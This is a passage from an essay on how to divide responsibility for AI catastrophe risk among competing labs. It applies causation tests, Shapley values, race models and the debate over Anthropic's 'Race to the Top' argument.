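Courts have the same difficulty, because they ordinarily ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. If two people set separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, neither person would be liable under this test.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test, building on the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose own test was largely identical (*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*). NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause of some harm if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually occurred and were together enough to bring about the harm, but would not have been enough without the act.

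A's system alone was enough for a catastrophe. Removing it from that set of one leaves an empty set, which is not enough, so A is a cause. The same is true of B and C. A harmless lab in the same race would not be a cause, because any set that was enough with it would also be enough without it. The test therefore separates a redundant cause from a bystander. The Shapley value also does this, but the marginal account does not.

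Legal scholars have received Wright's analysis well. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, wrote that no critic had undermined its central thrust. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reported that courts increasingly accept it once they learn of it. He also separates causation from legal responsibility and from the question of who finally pays.

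The main weakness is that Wright never defined "sufficient" precisely. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) argues this with one of Wright's own examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David is clearly the cause of her death. But poisoning the tea and drinking it look like a sufficient set for death, with Claire's act as a necessary element, so the test seems to count Claire as a cause too. Wright replied that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern answers that the set is just as sufficient without that condition, since Pamela dies either way. He adds that the list of conditions might never end. For example, some people could be immune to the poison, so the set would also have to include Pamela not being immune.

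The tea matters because labs are unlikely to cause the same catastrophe at the same instant, which makes an AI race more like Pamela's death than Parfit's case. If A's system caused a catastrophe in March and B's would have caused one in June, A would be in David's position and B in Claire's. Nobody would acquit David on the grounds that the tea would have killed Pamela within the hour. This is probably the hardest case for the difference premise, because the premise excuses the only person who killed anybody.

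### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number between 0 and 1, based on how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on a given agent. If an agent is a cause, and k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make its act decisive, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

An agent that is not a cause has degree 0. If the outcome already depends on the agent, no other change is needed, and the degree is 1.

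Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six voters is decisive and has degree of responsibility 1. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 victory, the degree falls to 1/501. Each supporter's responsibility shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

If A, B and C are each certain to cause a catastrophe on their own, two of them would have to leave the race before the third made a difference. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, which happens to equal its Shapley share. The two values differ if the catastrophe needs more than one lab, perhaps because a lab without rivals would take its time and make no mistakes. In every row of the table, all three labs are racing and the catastrophe is certain.

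| Labs needed for a catastrophe | Marginal contribution of each lab | Cause by the NESS test? | Degree of responsibility of each lab | Sum of the degrees | Shapley share of each lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | Yes | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 0 | Yes | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| All three | 100 points | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

The degrees sum to 1 only in the top row. In the elections they sum to about 1.8 after the 11–0 vote and to 6 after the 6–5 vote. This is reasonable because a degree of responsibility measures how close an agent was to being able to prevent the outcome alone, not the agent's share of the responsibility. In the bottom row any lab could have prevented the catastrophe by staying out, so it would be odd to tell each of them that it was only a third responsible. But dividing a bill requires shares that sum to the whole, which the degrees don't provide.

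Engineers can use the same number to measure redundancy. Chockler and Halpern note that when each of three interchangeable parts in a computer system has a degree of 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two. Redundancy among the labs is harmful, because the catastrophe can happen even if some of them stop.

Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and discusses several alternatives. One is to halve the degree with each extra change, which would give each lab in the top row 1/4. Another is to take account of size. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and can split them, another controls 3, and both support Mr B. Under the formula, the smaller voter has degree 1/2, because a single change by the larger voter, to a 4–4 split, would make the smaller one decisive. The degree would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had a thousand. By the same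 reasoning, a tiny lab could have the same degree as a giant one. Halpern suggests instead using the fraction of the larger voter's possible changes that would make the smaller one decisive, which is 3/8 in the example with 8 and 3 votes.

### Responsibility before and after the event

Both tests start from a catastrophe that has already happened. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, call this the backward view. They contrast it with a forward view, in which responsibility depends on how much power each agent has over the outcome before anything has happened. The distinction matters for AI because a catastrophe might leave nobody to assign responsibility afterwards.

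*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines both precisely. A group has forward responsibility for an outcome if its members could together guarantee avoiding it, whatever everyone else did, and no smaller part of the group could. A group has causal backward responsibility if it is one of the smallest groups that could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept to their actual strategies. A third kind, strategic backward responsibility, also requires that the group could have known at the time that it had this power. The paper then uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the individuals in these groups.

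If each of the three labs is certain to cause a catastrophe and none would react to the others, only all three together could have avoided it. Each then has a third of the responsibility under any of the three notions. The division can change when agents respond to one another. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, a car accident leaves three victims who each need one helper. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and only the first helps. If the other three would have refused whatever happened, each has a third of the causal responsibility. If the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third's share rises to two thirds, and the second and fourth have a sixth each.

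Suppose B and C would have stopped if A had, but A would have continued whatever they did. Then A alone could have prevented the catastrophe, and the same method assigns it all of the causal responsibility. A is no longer replaceable, although its system is no more dangerous than before. If A could not have known that the others would follow, the strategic notion still assigns each lab a third of the responsibility. Labs therefore have a reason to find out what their rivals would do, but some may have a reason to avoid finding out.

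Under this method, B and C have no causal responsibility in this case, which is hard to accept, since they built systems just as dangerous as A's. They score zero because the method treats their policy of following A as fixed, even though they chose it. "We only race because they do" is another version of the replaceability argument, and the method gives it too much weight.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt the NESS test to cases where agents control only probabilities. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. There was a 12% chance that both would have failed, so they assign that part of the risk to neither car. They use the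 Shapley value to split the remaining 88 percentage points, giving 64 to the first car and 24 to the second. The first car has the larger share because it was more likely to have prevented the crash by braking, even though both cars did the same thing.

Applied to AI, this approach would exclude any danger that even the most careful labs could not have avoided, and would assign more of the rest to labs that had better means of being safe. A lab that says it understands the dangers better than its rivals might therefore be assigned a larger share. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, though they hope their method can contribute to doing so.

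### From cause to blame

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten marksmen have degree of blame 1/10.

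Labs in a race are in much the same position, since none of them knows whose system will fail. If we count only the winner as responsible, the labs' degrees of blame for taking part equal their shares under the failing-winner key in the original example, 13.3% each for A and B and 6.7% for C. These degrees would be lower if the winner were replaceable. Halpern allows a version of the definition on which the person whose stone breaks a bottle has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 instead of 1 if a second stone was certain to break it a moment later. If a rival was certain to cause the same catastrophe soon afterwards, the winner's degree of responsibility would also halve, but it would still be far from zero.

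A lab could reduce its blame by persuading itself that its systems were safe, since the calculation uses its own beliefs. To prevent this, Chockler and Halpern ask what the agent should have believed. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug that harms people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor has no blame based on what he knew, but a great deal based on what he would have known if he had read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, a lab that skips a test for fear of what it might find would have little blame based on what it believed, but a lot based on what it should have believed.

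Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, both of which moral judgement seems to need. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) does compare alternatives. Its general measure of blameworthiness is how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with some reference action, with a minimum of zero. By this measure, a fully replaceable lab is blameless if the reference action is staying out of the race.

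For particular bad outcomes, however, Qi and colleagues add a standard of conduct. They consider an AI system that decides alone when it is confident and otherwise refers the case to a person. If the system makes a mistake without referring the case, they assign responsibility to the system and to whoever designed its rule for referring cases, even when the person would have made the same mistake, on the ground that the system should always consider asking for help. Similarly, a company that skipped a safety test would have failed to do something it ought to have done, even if the test would have missed the fault.

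In 1973, the English philosopher Bernard Williams published a story that illustrates the personal side of the problem. George is a chemist who badly needs work to support his family. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that refusing will not close the laboratory, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences mattered, George should accept. Williams disagreed because he thought that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, and that a person cannot treat his own deepest commitments as just one more consideration to weigh.

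Jonathan Glover, another English philosopher, was less sympathetic to people who avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it. In a 1975 paper, he examined how the excuse "it makes no difference whether or not I do it" can hide harm. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit had caused a hundredth of the harm.

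His principle rebuts the excuse that a lab's contribution is too small to matter, but it does not quite rebut the excuse that the lab is replaceable. A bandit who stayed at home would have left one more bean in every bowl, but if another bandit would have taken his place, the villagers would have gained nothing. For that case Glover looked to indirect effects, such as one person's participation making it easier for others to join in. A lab's entry can have this effect too, and the haste effect is a measurable form of it, at least in principle.

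Theories of complicity try to explain how a person can share in a wrong without making a difference to it. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their part changed the result. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where so many aircraft took part that a single airman's absence would have saved nobody. The idea applies better to an engineer in a lab than to a lab in an industry. The engineer intends to help build the system, but competing labs have no common project, and each would be glad if the others gave up. Kutz treated unorganised harms, such as pollution, as a harder case.

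In a 2013 book, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. They think it comes in degrees and can be the right choice. For example, an aid agency that feeds refugees in a camp run by killers may strengthen the killers, but the refugees may starve if it leaves. The agency may be right to stay even though it helps the killers by doing so.

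### How people respond to the excuse

The economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested how people behave when the outcome is less likely to depend on their own choice. In an experiment published in 2020, participants could take money and let a mouse die, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, eight mice died.

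In the group, a refusal saved mice only if the other seven people also refused. If each were equally likely to take the money or refuse it, that would happen once in 128 times. A refusal would then save eight mice once in 128 times, or a sixteenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. Significantly more people agreed to the killing in the groups, and their beliefs about whether their own choice would decide the outcome explained much of the difference. Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when the choice concerned a charity instead of mice, and the effect grew when people repeated the experiment.

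This is the replaceability argument, and the participants were roughly right about their chances of making a difference. But the mice died because enough people reasoned that way. The experiment shows that the excuse changes behaviour, though not whether the participants were justified. The excuse may also become more persuasive with practice, and labs make this kind of decision with every new model.

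Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied the excuse that someone else will do it. In experiments first circulated in 2017, they tested whether people were more willing to take a selfish action when another participant could take it instead. People acted selfishly more often if someone else would otherwise have done so, but only where no existing social norm classed the action as immoral.

If the same holds for companies, the excuse should be strongest where people have not yet agreed on what counts as wrong. Building frontier AI under competitive pressure is a fair example, since some people in the field think it is reckless and others think it is a duty. The excuse should be weaker for hiding a dangerous test result, which almost everyone already condemns. However, an experiment with small stakes for students is very different from a company's decisions, and a board has to answer to lawyers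 and investors.

People's judgements of others may be closer to the formal measures. Halpern cites a 2010 study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado as some evidence that people assign responsibility by something like the 1/(k + 1) rule. Later work suggested that people also consider how many different ways someone's act could have become decisive. If so, observers hold a replaceable agent less responsible, but still partly responsible.

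### When taking part lessens the harm

The replaceable agent has a better defence than the argument at the start of this section. George's colleague said that the other chemist would not only take the job but also do more damage. In the invented example, if a careless company would replace C, C's presence lowers the total risk by 6.7 points. This defence does not need the difference premise, because it justifies taking part without denying responsibility. C can admit that it is one of the causes if its system goes wrong, and still claim that taking part was right because it was the best C could do.

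A justification is harder to establish. It requires that a replacement would come and would be worse, and the people best placed to judge this usually have a financial interest in the answer. It also depends on what the agent does after joining. If George took the job and then worked as zealously as his rival would have, he would have no defence. He would have to remain less harmful than his rival for as long as he stayed, and if the rival left the field or the laboratory could no longer fill the post, he would have to reconsider whether to stay.

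A lab that is replaceable as a competitor is also not replaceable in everything it does. Even if its rivals would build the same systems, they could not disclose its test results or report its accidents. Whatever other labs do, it can perform these duties, and failing to perform them adds to the danger or breaks a standard of care.

The replaceability excuse is weakest when the labs' actions are judged together. Parfit's draft discusses a case from the philosopher Donald Regan in which two people each choose between the same two acts. The outcome is best if both choose the second act, second-best if both choose the first, and bad if they choose differently. Parfit says that if both choose the first, each acts rightly, because switching alone would have made the outcome worse, but together they act wrongly, because they could have reached the best outcome. Two racing labs may be in this position,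 which is close to the stag hunt that Krueger described. Each could then truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing or even make things worse. AI companies disagreed about this in 2026.

Parfit thought that the people in Regan's case should each do their part in the best joint outcome if they had reason to expect the same of the other. Labs may lack that reason, but unlike those people they can communicate, publish what they would do if others stopped, and ask governments to impose rules on all of them. A lab that says it races only because the others do therefore has a reason to try these things. If it doesn't try, it can no longer treat its rivals' conduct as something it simply has to accept.

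If a lab really is replaceable, it cannot reduce the danger by leaving the race on its own, so it loses that reason to leave. Its degree of responsibility may also fall, from 1 to 1/3 when three labs are interchangeable. It is still a cause of what its own system does, and still answerable for how carefully it built that system. It also has as much reason as its rivals to seek an agreement to stop, because if each of the three labs is certain to cause a catastrophe, preventing one requires all three to stop.

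## How the verdict on a safety-focused lab depends on the account

George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's story, could defend taking the weapons job by pointing out that the other candidate would do more damage. A safety-focused entrant, meaning a lab that joins the race on the ground that its presence makes the outcome safer, offers the same defence. Lab C is the safety-focused entrant in the invented example, and the table gives its figure on each account, in percentage points of the total 33.3% risk.

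| Account | C's figure | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | −1.7 | The actual race with a race between A and B alone |
| Shapley value | +1.1 | Each group of labs C could join, with and without C |
| Share by chance of being the failing winner | +6.7 | Nothing; it is a portion of the total |
| Equal share | +11.1 | Nothing; it is a portion of the total |

Whether C's figure is positive or negative depends on who would be racing without it. On the marginal account, A and B would be, and they are three times as dangerous as C, so C lowers the risk. In a third of the Shapley orders, nobody would be, so C adds 10 points of risk. The two average shares ignore who would be racing without C, so its danger can only count against it.

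All four figures come from the same table of risks. C's spokesman could say that the race is safer with C in it, a critic could reply that C is responsible for a fifth of the risk, and both would be right.

### How much haste it takes

C's figures are sensitive to the size of the haste effect. If each lab beyond the first adds h points instead of 5, then

C's marginal contribution = h − 6.7

C's Shapley value = (2/3 × h) − 2.2

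The negative number in each line is the benefit of C sometimes winning instead of A or B. The Shapley value includes only a third of that benefit, because the 10 points C adds when it enters first cancel the 10 points it subtracts from the winner's danger when it enters second. It includes two thirds of the effect of haste, because C has another developer to hurry in four of the six orders.

| Haste per extra lab (h) | Marginal | Shapley | Failing-winner share | Equal share |
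|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.7 | −2.2 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| 3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| 5 | −1.7 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 13.1 |

C's Shapley value turns positive when h passes 3.3 points, and its marginal contribution turns positive when h passes 6.7. Between those values, C adds risk on one account but not on the other, so two people could agree on every probability in the example and still disagree about C.

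C's own danger has similar thresholds. With haste back at 5 points, C lowers the risk on the marginal account if its danger is below 15%, half that of its rivals. Its Shapley value is negative only if its danger is below about 8%. Being safer than its rivals is therefore not enough for C to lower the risk on either account.

### Rivals who follow the example

In the scenario so far, C has had no influence on how careful A and B are. But a careful lab can lower its rivals' risk through its example, its research or its influence on policy, an effect called a spillover. If C's presence lowers each rival's danger from 30% to 27%, the total risk falls from 33.3% to 31.3%.

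| Account | C without spillover | C with spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | −1.7 | −3.7 |
| Shapley value | 1.1 | about 0 |
| Failing-winner share | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Equal share | 11.1 | 10.4 |

On the marginal account, C gets credit for the whole 2-point fall, since none of it would have happened without C. The Shapley value gives C 1.2 of the 2 points and A and B 0.4 each, because C's example has no effect unless another developer follows it. That seems fair, though A and B may be following only because their customers demand it. C's failing-winner share again stays the same, while A's and B's each fall by a point.

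The spillover also raises the thresholds for haste, to 5.1 points for the Shapley value and 8.7 for the marginal contribution. A careful lab with influence can therefore hurry its rivals more before either figure becomes unfavorable to it. But the gap between the thresholds widens slightly, so a spillover of this size does not bring the two accounts closer to agreement.

### What race models give for the haste effect

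Economists and others have tried to derive haste from the labs' incentives. Their models do not give a value for h, and their results differ even on whether adding a competitor makes things worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) gave the early standard version of the race model. Several teams race to build the first AI, and each can finish sooner by skimping on precautions. The model's equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In that equilibrium, more teams can mean more danger, and so can more enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning. Both effects can occur under some settings, so the model supports a positive h without guaranteeing one.

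In a paper the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated in June 2026, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, being first to AGI is worth a great deal, but AGI may also bring about what they call doom. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. As more firms divide the industry's fixed pool of resources, they shift towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

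They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when their number is below a critical level, but that above it they expect to lose and race anyway. Dziuda, one of the three, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is the replaceability argument, used here to predict what firms will do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and calls the conditions under which firms rush ahead at an expected loss the "suicide region".

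The result on the number of firms assumes that a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, and this assumption matters a lot for a lab like C. A newcomer that raises money nobody would otherwise have spent on AI enlarges the pool. In the model, larger resources per firm can fund more safety as well as more speed when the number of firms is below the critical number, but they make doom more likely when it is above. The number of companies alone therefore doesn't determine a real entrant's haste effect, and a constant 5 points per newcomer is too simple.

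Polborn, another of the three, had earlier found that more competitors can make a race safer. In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, everyone ends up with a working system and they compete for a prize. A system with looser restrictions is more powerful and so more likely to win, but the chance of catastrophe depends on the loosest system that anyone builds. Two competitors each have a strong reason to loosen their restrictions a little, because a small advantage may well decide the contest. In a larger field a small advantage decides less. Part of the incentive to loosen is proportional to

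(N − 1) / N²

where N is the number of competitors. This comes to 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. The other part is the fear of losing everything, which also weakens as N rises, because each competitor has less chance of a prize to lose. Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case if the prize is small compared with the cost of catastrophe. His formula implies that going from two competitors to three eases the pressure only if the most reckless of them values winning less than it fears a catastrophe. That would normally hold for human extinction, though perhaps not for a leader who regards defeat as nearly as bad.

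Polborn's model also weakens the case for C. A competitor that keeps tighter restrictions than the most reckless one reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any stable outcome without randomised choices, all competitors therefore choose the same level of restriction, however much they differ in their fear of catastrophe. C would end up running the same risks as A and B. Its entry could still help by turning a race of two into a race of three, but that benefit would not depend on its good intentions.

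In these models, firms choose once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, pacing can be an equilibrium and racing cannot. In between, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The model does not include a third firm, but it suggests that an entrant's haste effect could be small or very large, since a newcomer might end existing restraint or help start it.

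In their model, faster safety progress widens the range of conditions under which pacing can last, so a lab whose published research sped up that progress would help its rivals hold back. That research would not prevent a race by itself, since racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm can develop. In the pacing equilibrium, only the leader stops and waits, while the firm behind always races to catch up. Danger depends on the leader's system alone, so a cautious firm in second place reduces it only by changing how the leader behaves.

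The models also differ on openness. *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger can rise as teams learn more about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that breaks the restraint gets further ahead before its rival notices. A careful lab that publishes what its models can do might therefore increase the danger or make restraint easier to sustain, depending on the model. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide to companies that watch one another month by month.

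### Anthropic's argument

Amodei claims that a company run as he intended could leave AI less dangerous than if the company had never existed. That baseline places the claim in the marginal account. In his November 2026 essay, he describes this as the theory on which he helped found Anthropic, and he says separately that the company's record bears it out.

He argues that Anthropic's responsible practices spread to other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract good staff, and rivals who want those staff have to adopt similar practices. Detailed public reports on risk improve outside oversight. He tells candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much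 more interested in the practice.

Amodei adds that by a Race to the Top he does not mean hurrying to finish a safe system before a rival finishes a dangerous one. Taken literally, this removes the advantage that gave C its negative figure, which came entirely from C winning in place of A and B. If C never wins, A and B each win half the time, and C affects the risk only by setting an example and making the others hurry. With the 3-point spillover, the winner's danger is 27% and haste adds 10 points, for a total of 37%, compared with 35% without C. C would then raise the risk by 2 points, and its example would have to lower each rival's danger by more than 5 points to outweigh the added haste.

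*Claude's Constitution* still argues for having safety-focused labs at the frontier, and that argument depends on who builds the most capable systems. A defender of Anthropic can use this argument and also argue that rivals copy good practices, but the two need separate evidence. Examples of such copying don't show whether Anthropic would handle a superhuman system more safely than its rivals would.

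In the essay, Amodei also concedes the main objection, that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In the example, suppose that C can follow or lead. As a follower, it adds 5 points of haste and lowers each rival's danger by 3. As the leader, it adds 8 points and lowers each rival's danger by 6, with its chance of winning unchanged. C's marginal contribution reduces risk by 3.7 points if it follows but by only 2.7 if it leads, even though leading doubles the spillover. Because the rivals win only two times in three, each extra point of haste must lower each rival's danger by 1.5 points to break even. If leading also made C more likely to win, the comparison could easily go the other way.

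There is some evidence of spillover between labs. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees, and OpenAI followed. But thezvi, who thought the commitment excellent, reported that the labs were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The effect of Anthropic's commitment on total risk also depends on what OpenAI would have done without it, which nobody knows.

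There is also evidence against the claim that rivals copy Anthropic. Its filters for biological questions are strict enough to block legitimate research, and in a reply that thezvi reproduced in a separate post, Amodei complained that competitors sometimes sell against the company by advertising looser ones. In this case, customer demand favors weaker safeguards. This is only one case, and competitors' filters could be looser than Anthropic's but still stricter than they would have been without it. Still, the complaint carries weight because Amodei has the most reason to report that rivals copy his company.

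Spillover can also happen through policy. Amodei credits Anthropic with a key part in passing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and has called for powers to block the release of dangerous models. A sceptic may suspect that the company wants rules because they suit it. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, firms can profit from common rules because they no longer need to cut safety to keep up. On the marginal account, the company's motive is irrelevant, and it gets credit only for the difference its support made to the risk.

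### Acceleration

Many of Anthropic's critics accept the marginal account and dispute the numbers. One of them, thezvi, complains that Anthropic induces others to race both towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and to the top. He thinks the "top" is still well short of safe, and if he is right, that is a bad trade. In the terms of the example, he believes h is large and the spillover is real but small. He is also wary of Amodei's evidence from recruits, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite a practice the company is proud of, and the rival may then overrate how much that practice matters to applicants.

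thezvi's other point compares Anthropic in the lead with Anthropic slightly behind, rather than with a world without Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that a company can run the Race to the Top from second place, though with less force, and thezvi takes this as a reason not to race for first. In the example with the follower and the leader, C makes the world safer than it would be without C, but its decision to lead makes the world less safe by a point. Both are claims about marginal effects, and showing that a company should exist does not show that it should race for the lead.

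The choice of baseline also matters in an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin listed things Anthropic had done that seemed inconsistent with its call to slow down. Four concerned speed: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending to accelerate AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI development. According to thezvi's account, Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and began before his call for pacing. That is a good answer if the baseline is another company in Anthropic's place, since any frontier lab would presumably have signed such deals, but it does not help if the baseline is a world without Anthropic, unless rivals would have bought the same chips.

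Amodei also offered a longer list of choices that had been commercially costly and, in his view, good for safety, among them the delayed release of Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. He thought it far outweighed Calvin's. Such a list compares Anthropic with a company that cares only about profit and sits in the same position. It is useful evidence about character, and so about blame. It is weaker evidence about risk, because what a choice costs the company may have little to do with how much danger it removes. (Amodei does claim a direct effect for the Mythos delay, which he says gave many companies time to secure their systems.)

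The comparison with a world without the company also depends on an assumption about where its staff would have gone, which matters especially for a lab that attracts careful people. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the company has since hired many of the researchers who care most about safety. If C did not exist, its careful staff might be working at A and B. If they had lowered each rival's danger from 30% to 25%, the risk without C would be 30% instead of 35%, and C's marginal contribution would be plus 3.3 points. A reduction of only 1.7 points at each rival would bring C's contribution up to zero. But those researchers might have had little say at a less sympathetic company, or have left the field.

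### Accepting the comparison and still objecting

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worked through most of these considerations when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he judged the company good for the world in expectation. Frontier companies can do some useful work that outsiders cannot easily do, such as showing how to test for danger or producing credible evidence of it, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do it. He thought the value of this work outweighed the company's "marginal role" in speeding up the race and in risky development. He also felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic than with it, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be.

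This is the marginal account with absence as the baseline, which is also Amodei's. Carlsmith adds the concern about concentrating safety researchers in one company, but he treats it as a question about where each researcher should work, and accepts that his own move adds to the concentration. He also says that the company's overall effect does not settle whether he should join, since a researcher's marginal effect on risk can have the opposite sign from the lab's. In the example with 8 points of haste, C raises the total risk by 1.3 points, but a researcher who cut C's danger from 10% to 7% would still lower the total by a point.

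Yet in the same essay he puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause this or play an important part in it. He writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk", and he includes Anthropic. He does not think the benefits of advanced AI currently justify the danger of any company developing superintelligence.

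Carlsmith's two judgments are consistent because they rest on different accounts. A company imposes a risk only if the risk is its own, and the failing-winner share is the closest measure of that. C's share is 6.7 points, even though its presence in the race lowers the total risk from 35% to 33.3%. People are therefore better off with C in the race, but they are also exposed to a danger that C created without asking them. Carlsmith holds that this exposure remains an objection even after one grants the benefit.

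He also uses a different baseline for that objection, comparing the risk with what "a prudent and coordinated civilization would accept", which is a standard of due care for the whole industry. By that standard, C's improvement on A and B matters little. If the limit were 1%, a race with C would exceed it by 32.3 points and a race without C by 34. He favours enforced restraint on everyone, so that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Readers have some reason to treat his view with care, since he expected to accept shares in Anthropic and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

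thezvi makes a similar distinction when he writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The first half compares Anthropic with the labs that would lead in its place, and the second compares it with what he thinks the problem requires. How Anthropic looks therefore depends on how hard a person thinks the problem is. If careful work with present methods can solve it, a lab that works carefully adds little danger of its own, and its example is worth copying. If those methods will fail however carefully a lab applies them, C's danger is close to that of A and B. C then gains almost nothing by winning in their place, and the haste remains.

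A more radical objection does not depend on the comparison. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised campaigners who hold that companies aware of the danger must stop on their own, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them. In reply, thezvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defended the view that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself. A marginal defence relies on the race continuing without the lab, which the campaigners' position makes irrelevant. Nor does the objection require dividing the total, since it applies to any lab that knowingly takes part in building the dangerous thing. A, B and C all do that, so C's better figures would at most reduce the wrong. Whether a lab should stop alone is a separate question about decisions.

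## Using the accounts to decide and to assign liability

A lab deciding whether to stop can change only the risk from its future actions. It may be unable to undo part of its share, for instance because rivals have copied its methods. If 6 of the 16.1 points in A's Shapley value came from research it had already published, closing A would not remove those 6 points, but they would still belong in an account of what A had done.

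A share can also mislead when no one has acted yet. Suppose a donor has $5,000 and two charities to choose from. The first could save three lives with the money but has no use for more, and another donor is 99.9% likely to fund it anyway. The second would save one life, and nobody else will fund it. If we treat the two donors as players, either of whom could fund the first charity, each has a Shapley value of 1.5 lives for doing so. Funding the second charity has a Shapley value of only one life, so a donor who maximised his own Shapley value would choose the first. He would save 0.003 additional lives on average (0.1% of three) instead of one.

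The Shapley value goes wrong here because it gives half the weight to the order in which this donor comes first, although the chance that the charity needs him is only one in a thousand. But a marginal estimate must include indirect effects. If his gift to the first charity freed the other donor's $5,000, and that money saved a life elsewhere, the two gifts would do almost exactly the same good. A lab with a spare research team has a similar choice between a safety test that its rivals are about to run and a less valuable one that nobody else has planned.

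The usual reply is that marginal reasoning can fail when everyone uses it. Suppose each donor thinks the other will almost certainly fund the first charity, so each saves one life elsewhere. Together they save two people when they could have saved four. Their beliefs are wrong, and they could have corrected them by talking to each other.

The failure can also happen when nobody has a false belief. Suppose a clinic would save five lives but can open only if two donors each give $5,000. Each donor expects the other to give elsewhere, and each is right, so giving to the clinic alone would waste the money. Both give elsewhere, and together they save two lives instead of five. Better predictions would not help, so the donors need a way to change what each can expect of the other.

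### Deciding together

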